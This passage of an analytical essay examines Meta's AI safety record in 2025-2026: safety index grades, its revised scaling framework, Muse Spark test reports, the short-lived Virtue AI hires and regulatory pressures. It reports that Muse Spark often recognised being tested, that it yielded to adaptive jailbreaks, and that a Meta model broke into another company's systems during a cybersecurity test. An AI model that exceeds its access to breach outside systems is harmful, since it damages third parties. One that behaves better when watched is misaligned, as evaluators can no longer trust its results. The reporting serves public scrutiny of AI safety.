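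The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Meta a D in December 2025 and ranked it sixth of eight companies. In July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Meta a D+ and ranked it fourth of nine.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Risk assessment | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- |
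| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ |

Meta would have risen to fourth place even if its score had not improved, because xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which were just ahead of it in December, had both dropped below 0.9 by July. Meta's score rose by 0.22 points, about a fifth of a letter grade. Some of that increase may be chance, because grading depends partly on judgement and the panel's membership changed slightly.

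The lower grade for current harms is hard to interpret. The institute kept its 35 old indicators and added two in this domain, on how a company responds to serious incidents and how it handles military use of its AI. One panellist called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and mentioned a $375 million jury finding against it. The panel may therefore have given more weight to harm Meta had already done, even if its products had not become worse since December. Meta had also dropped an earlier ban on military uses, but the panellists explicitly criticised only Anthropic for its military work.

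A researcher comparing employers in July 2026 would still have seen a clear difference in safety grades. Meta scored 0.69 points below Google DeepMind and 1.34 below Anthropic, somewhat smaller gaps than in the first edition of the index. It scored 0.96 below OpenAI, a larger gap than before. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades cover the safety documents Meta published in the spring but nothing that happened over the summer.

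### A broader framework with a weaker promise

In April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark, Meta replaced its 2025 safety framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Under the old framework, a model counted as critically dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Meta now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one, so a dangerous ability can count even if a competitor's model already has it. Meta also added loss of human control to the risks it tests for.

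Meta says it usually tests models before adding safeguards, and with the tools that users would have. This addresses one of the institute's complaints about the Llama 3.1 trials, which was that Meta had not mentioned removing the safeguards. Meta also promises to publish a "preparedness report" for each frontier release and a "model spec", which describes how its models should behave and says they should accept being shut down.

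Meta's promise to pause, however, became weaker. In February 2025 Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical level and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The matching sentence in the new framework leaves out those words and refers only to a table of measures. Elsewhere, the framework says Meta would develop or deploy a dangerous model once it has put safeguards in place and checked them. That condition is less definite than a promise to stop.

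The Future of Life Institute concluded that Meta, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had backslid on its commitment to pause. One panellist thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". This is a problem for Amodei's race to the top, because companies that copy a leader's good practices to keep up in recruiting can also copy its retreats. Once Anthropic has dropped a promise, Meta can drop it too without raising its reputation premium.

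Panellists praised Meta's threat modelling but objected that the company did not disclose its thresholds and gave its board no power over deployment. Under the new framework, chief AI officer Wang or a director of alignment and risk who reports to him can approve a model. Wang also runs the division that builds the models, so he has a strong incentive to release them.

### What Meta disclosed about Muse

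Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, is more than 150 pages long. When Meta released Llama 4 a year earlier, it published hardly any detail about its tests for dangerous abilities.

Before adding safeguards, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and rated it "high risk". It then trained the model to refuse such requests and set up monitoring for persistent misuse. Meta judged that these measures reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". In Meta's tests, the finished product refused 98% of dangerous biology requests in one set and 99.4% of dangerous chemistry requests in another, higher rates than the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models Meta tested.

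Meta also published unfavorable results for its model, Muse Spark. Automated attackers that adapted their requests over several turns got Muse Spark to break its content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of harmful tasks for AI agents, Muse Spark complied with 26% of requests, compared with about 10% for GPT-5.4 and about 8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta described most of its agent tests as a baseline for the future, because Muse Spark could not yet use people's other apps on their behalf. By September, Meta was offering an assistant that could send emails and shop, and Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, had to explain how far users could trust it.

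Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, found that Muse Spark more often showed awareness of being tested than any other model it had examined. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, a danger Jacob Coxon warned about when he left Anthropic. Meta investigated and found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to launch.

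Meta kept up the practice with later models. *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that a version built for longer reasoning stayed at the same risk levels. *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated 9 July 2026, again found a high risk before safeguards, and Meta released the model after adding them. In all these cases, Meta's own staff decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

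### A break-in during testing

On 5 August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), a CNN story. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that a mistake by Meta's testing partner had given the model internet access. TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* identified the partner as the security firm Irregular.

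In a statement quoted by Reuters, Meta said its AI model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", much as other companies' models had done. CBS News reported that it was the third such case in a few weeks (*Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had better safety grades than Meta, had disclosed their cases earlier.

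The break-in therefore gave candidates little reason to think worse of Meta than of its main rivals. But it shows how much can go wrong at a company that follows its own framework. Less than a month before the disclosure, Meta had rated the loss-of-control risk of Muse Spark 1.1 "moderate or lower". That rating mostly concerns whether a model could undermine Meta's tests and monitoring, and a model can evidently harm an outside company without being able to undermine either.

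### The Virtue AI experts

In June 2026 Meta hired the three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that sells safety tools to businesses, along with the rest of its team. The company's products attack AI systems to find their weaknesses and protect the systems while they run, according to Sina Finance's *Meta智能实验室招揽Virtue AI创始人团队* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. Meta did not disclose the terms. Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* that the founders would help stress-test and improve Meta's safety protocols.

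One founder was Dawn Song, the security expert whom Meta made vice-president of AI research. The others were Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, according to 전 (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속*, a Korean news report. Hiring them looked like a good test of Hirschman's idea of voice because they had expertise Meta needed, one had a senior title, and they arrived as a group, so nobody would have to argue for safety alone.

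The arrangement lasted just over three months. On 2 October, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta was letting the Virtue employees go. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" and blamed clashing work styles. He added that MSL remained focused on safety, alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and severe risks from frontier models.

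A clash of work styles could mean ordinary friction between a start-up and a huge company, or it could be a polite description of a disagreement about safety. Meta's leaders had some reason to disagree with Song. In July she was one of more than 1,100 AI company employees who signed the statement asking the US government to develop a way of slowing AI development, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. A month later Zuckerberg published an essay that Platformer read as treating even a month's delay to American models as a danger. There is no evidence that Meta dismissed anyone over the July statement, and it had hired Song even though she had already signed at least one earlier statement, the 2023 one about extinction.

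The Virtue team can't have caused Meta's main improvements, because Meta published its framework and the first Muse report before the team arrived. Three months is also very little time to change how a company of nearly 80,000 people works. The episode does show that safety experts had much less power over Meta than the researchers who built its models. When Shengjia Zhao reportedly threatened to leave in 2025, Meta gave him a better title. In 2026 Meta ended the arrangement with Virtue, even though this was bound to look bad to any recruit who cared about safety.

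Employees who stay to argue for safety also have to consider how Meta treats people who complain. Meta's framework promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, but all reports will eventually reach Wang, among others. The Future of Life Institute thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but its panel marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases.

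### Wang's warning

Wang gave the most dramatic warning from inside Meta on 22 November 2026, when he wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving. Two days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Wang thought models would soon be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without limits. He also criticised others in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe.

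Wang did not propose banning recursive self-improvement. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes a later post in which he said Zuckerberg had called on all labs, including Meta, to use the "vast majority" of their computing power to serve people and customers. That would limit the share of computing power for self-improvement but still allow a great deal of self-improvement. Meta expected to spend at least $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely for AI. A tenth of that is $13.5 billion, more than nine times the middle estimate of what it pays its 50 recruits in a year.

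Zuckerberg's August essay doesn't support a ban either. According to a critical account in Platformer, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, he proposed monitoring if labs achieve recursive self-improvement. He argued that the best way to a good future was to deliver superintelligence to everyone, and was surprised that other developers' talk was "so filled with doom". Wang sounded much more like those developers than like Zuckerberg.

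His post was a personal opinion that Meta did not adopt as policy, but few opinions at Meta matter more, because the framework lets him approve or hold back a model. He said Meta was investing more in safety every day and pointed to its months-long delay of Muse. If Meta delayed Muse to make it safer, that is better evidence of caution than any essay, because Meta was so far behind its rivals that it had a lot to lose by waiting. Lichtenberg does not report what Meta did during the delay.

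### What else could have caused the changes

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, explains much of the new framework. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to large developers of the most capable models, including Meta.

| What the California law requires | What Meta promises in the 2026 framework |
|---|---|
| Treat a model's escape from human control as a catastrophic risk | Tests for loss of control |
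| Publish a report when releasing a new frontier model | A preparedness report for each release |
| Explain why parts of a document are missing | Reasons for any redactions |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally | Summaries of those risks for the relevant authorities, as appropriate |
| Let staff report dangers anonymously and keep them informed | Anonymous reports, with regular updates |

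Meta says staff will be able to report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is almost exactly the wording of the law. Meta would have had to take most of these measures even if it had no trouble attracting researchers.

Other companies' behaviour supports this explanation. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic had little trouble hiring, so a shortage of willing recruits can't be the common cause.

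Europe's influence on Meta is less clear. The company refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but the AI Act still applies to it. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models. Meta therefore can't avoid those duties by publishing the weights of its best models. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it planned to publish the weights.

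Meta sees regulation as a serious burden. Platformer reports that the company has created four political action committees to fight state AI laws and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. Meta probably expects these laws to change what it does, since it is resisting them so hard.

Meta gives a different reason in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post that introduced the framework, saying that more advanced models need a more advanced approach to safety. The post does not mention recruitment. This explanation is convenient, but it fits the test results. Once Muse Spark had reached the high-risk level, Meta could not have released it under its own rules without better safeguards. Documentation as weak as Llama 4's would also have looked much worse for a model with such abilities.

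Lawsuits are more likely to have caused changes in child safety than tests for biological weapons. Besides the $375 million jury finding, Meta faced demands from four states for $1.4 trillion in penalties over harm to children, Platformer reports. States often get far less than they ask for, but the jury's figure alone is about half of the $710 million a year that Meta would be paying if its safety record had doubled the price of all 50 recruits. Plaintiffs also specify the conduct that has to change, which researchers who decline an offer usually don't do.

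These causes do not explain why Meta publishes a model spec, invites Apollo Research to test its models and prints comparisons in which rivals do better. California requires none of this, and Meta may be doing it to impress recruits. Meta also promises its director of alignment and risk enough staff, money and computing power for first-rate safety work. A safety researcher like Jan Leike would want such a promise before joining.

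Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). He has an interest in believing this, and he did not single out Meta or mention recruiting. A company might care about its grade because of regulators, customers, journalists or researchers. Recruiters' notes on why candidates declined, or a memo proposing a safety measure to attract them, would be much better evidence that hiring pressure affected Meta's safety practices.

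The people Meta hired may have influenced its safety practices more than those who refused to join. Meta now has a Scaling Framework, preparedness reports and plans for a model spec, and these names resemble OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Model Spec and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Meta's staff could have picked up the terms from public documents, but employees from other labs would also have been used to working this way. The contact named on the first Muse report is Summer Yue, who worked under Wang at Scale AI before moving to Meta. If recruits like her brought higher standards, Meta became more careful because they were willing to join. That is closer to what Hirschman called voice, which means trying to change an organization from within, than to talent-market pressure.
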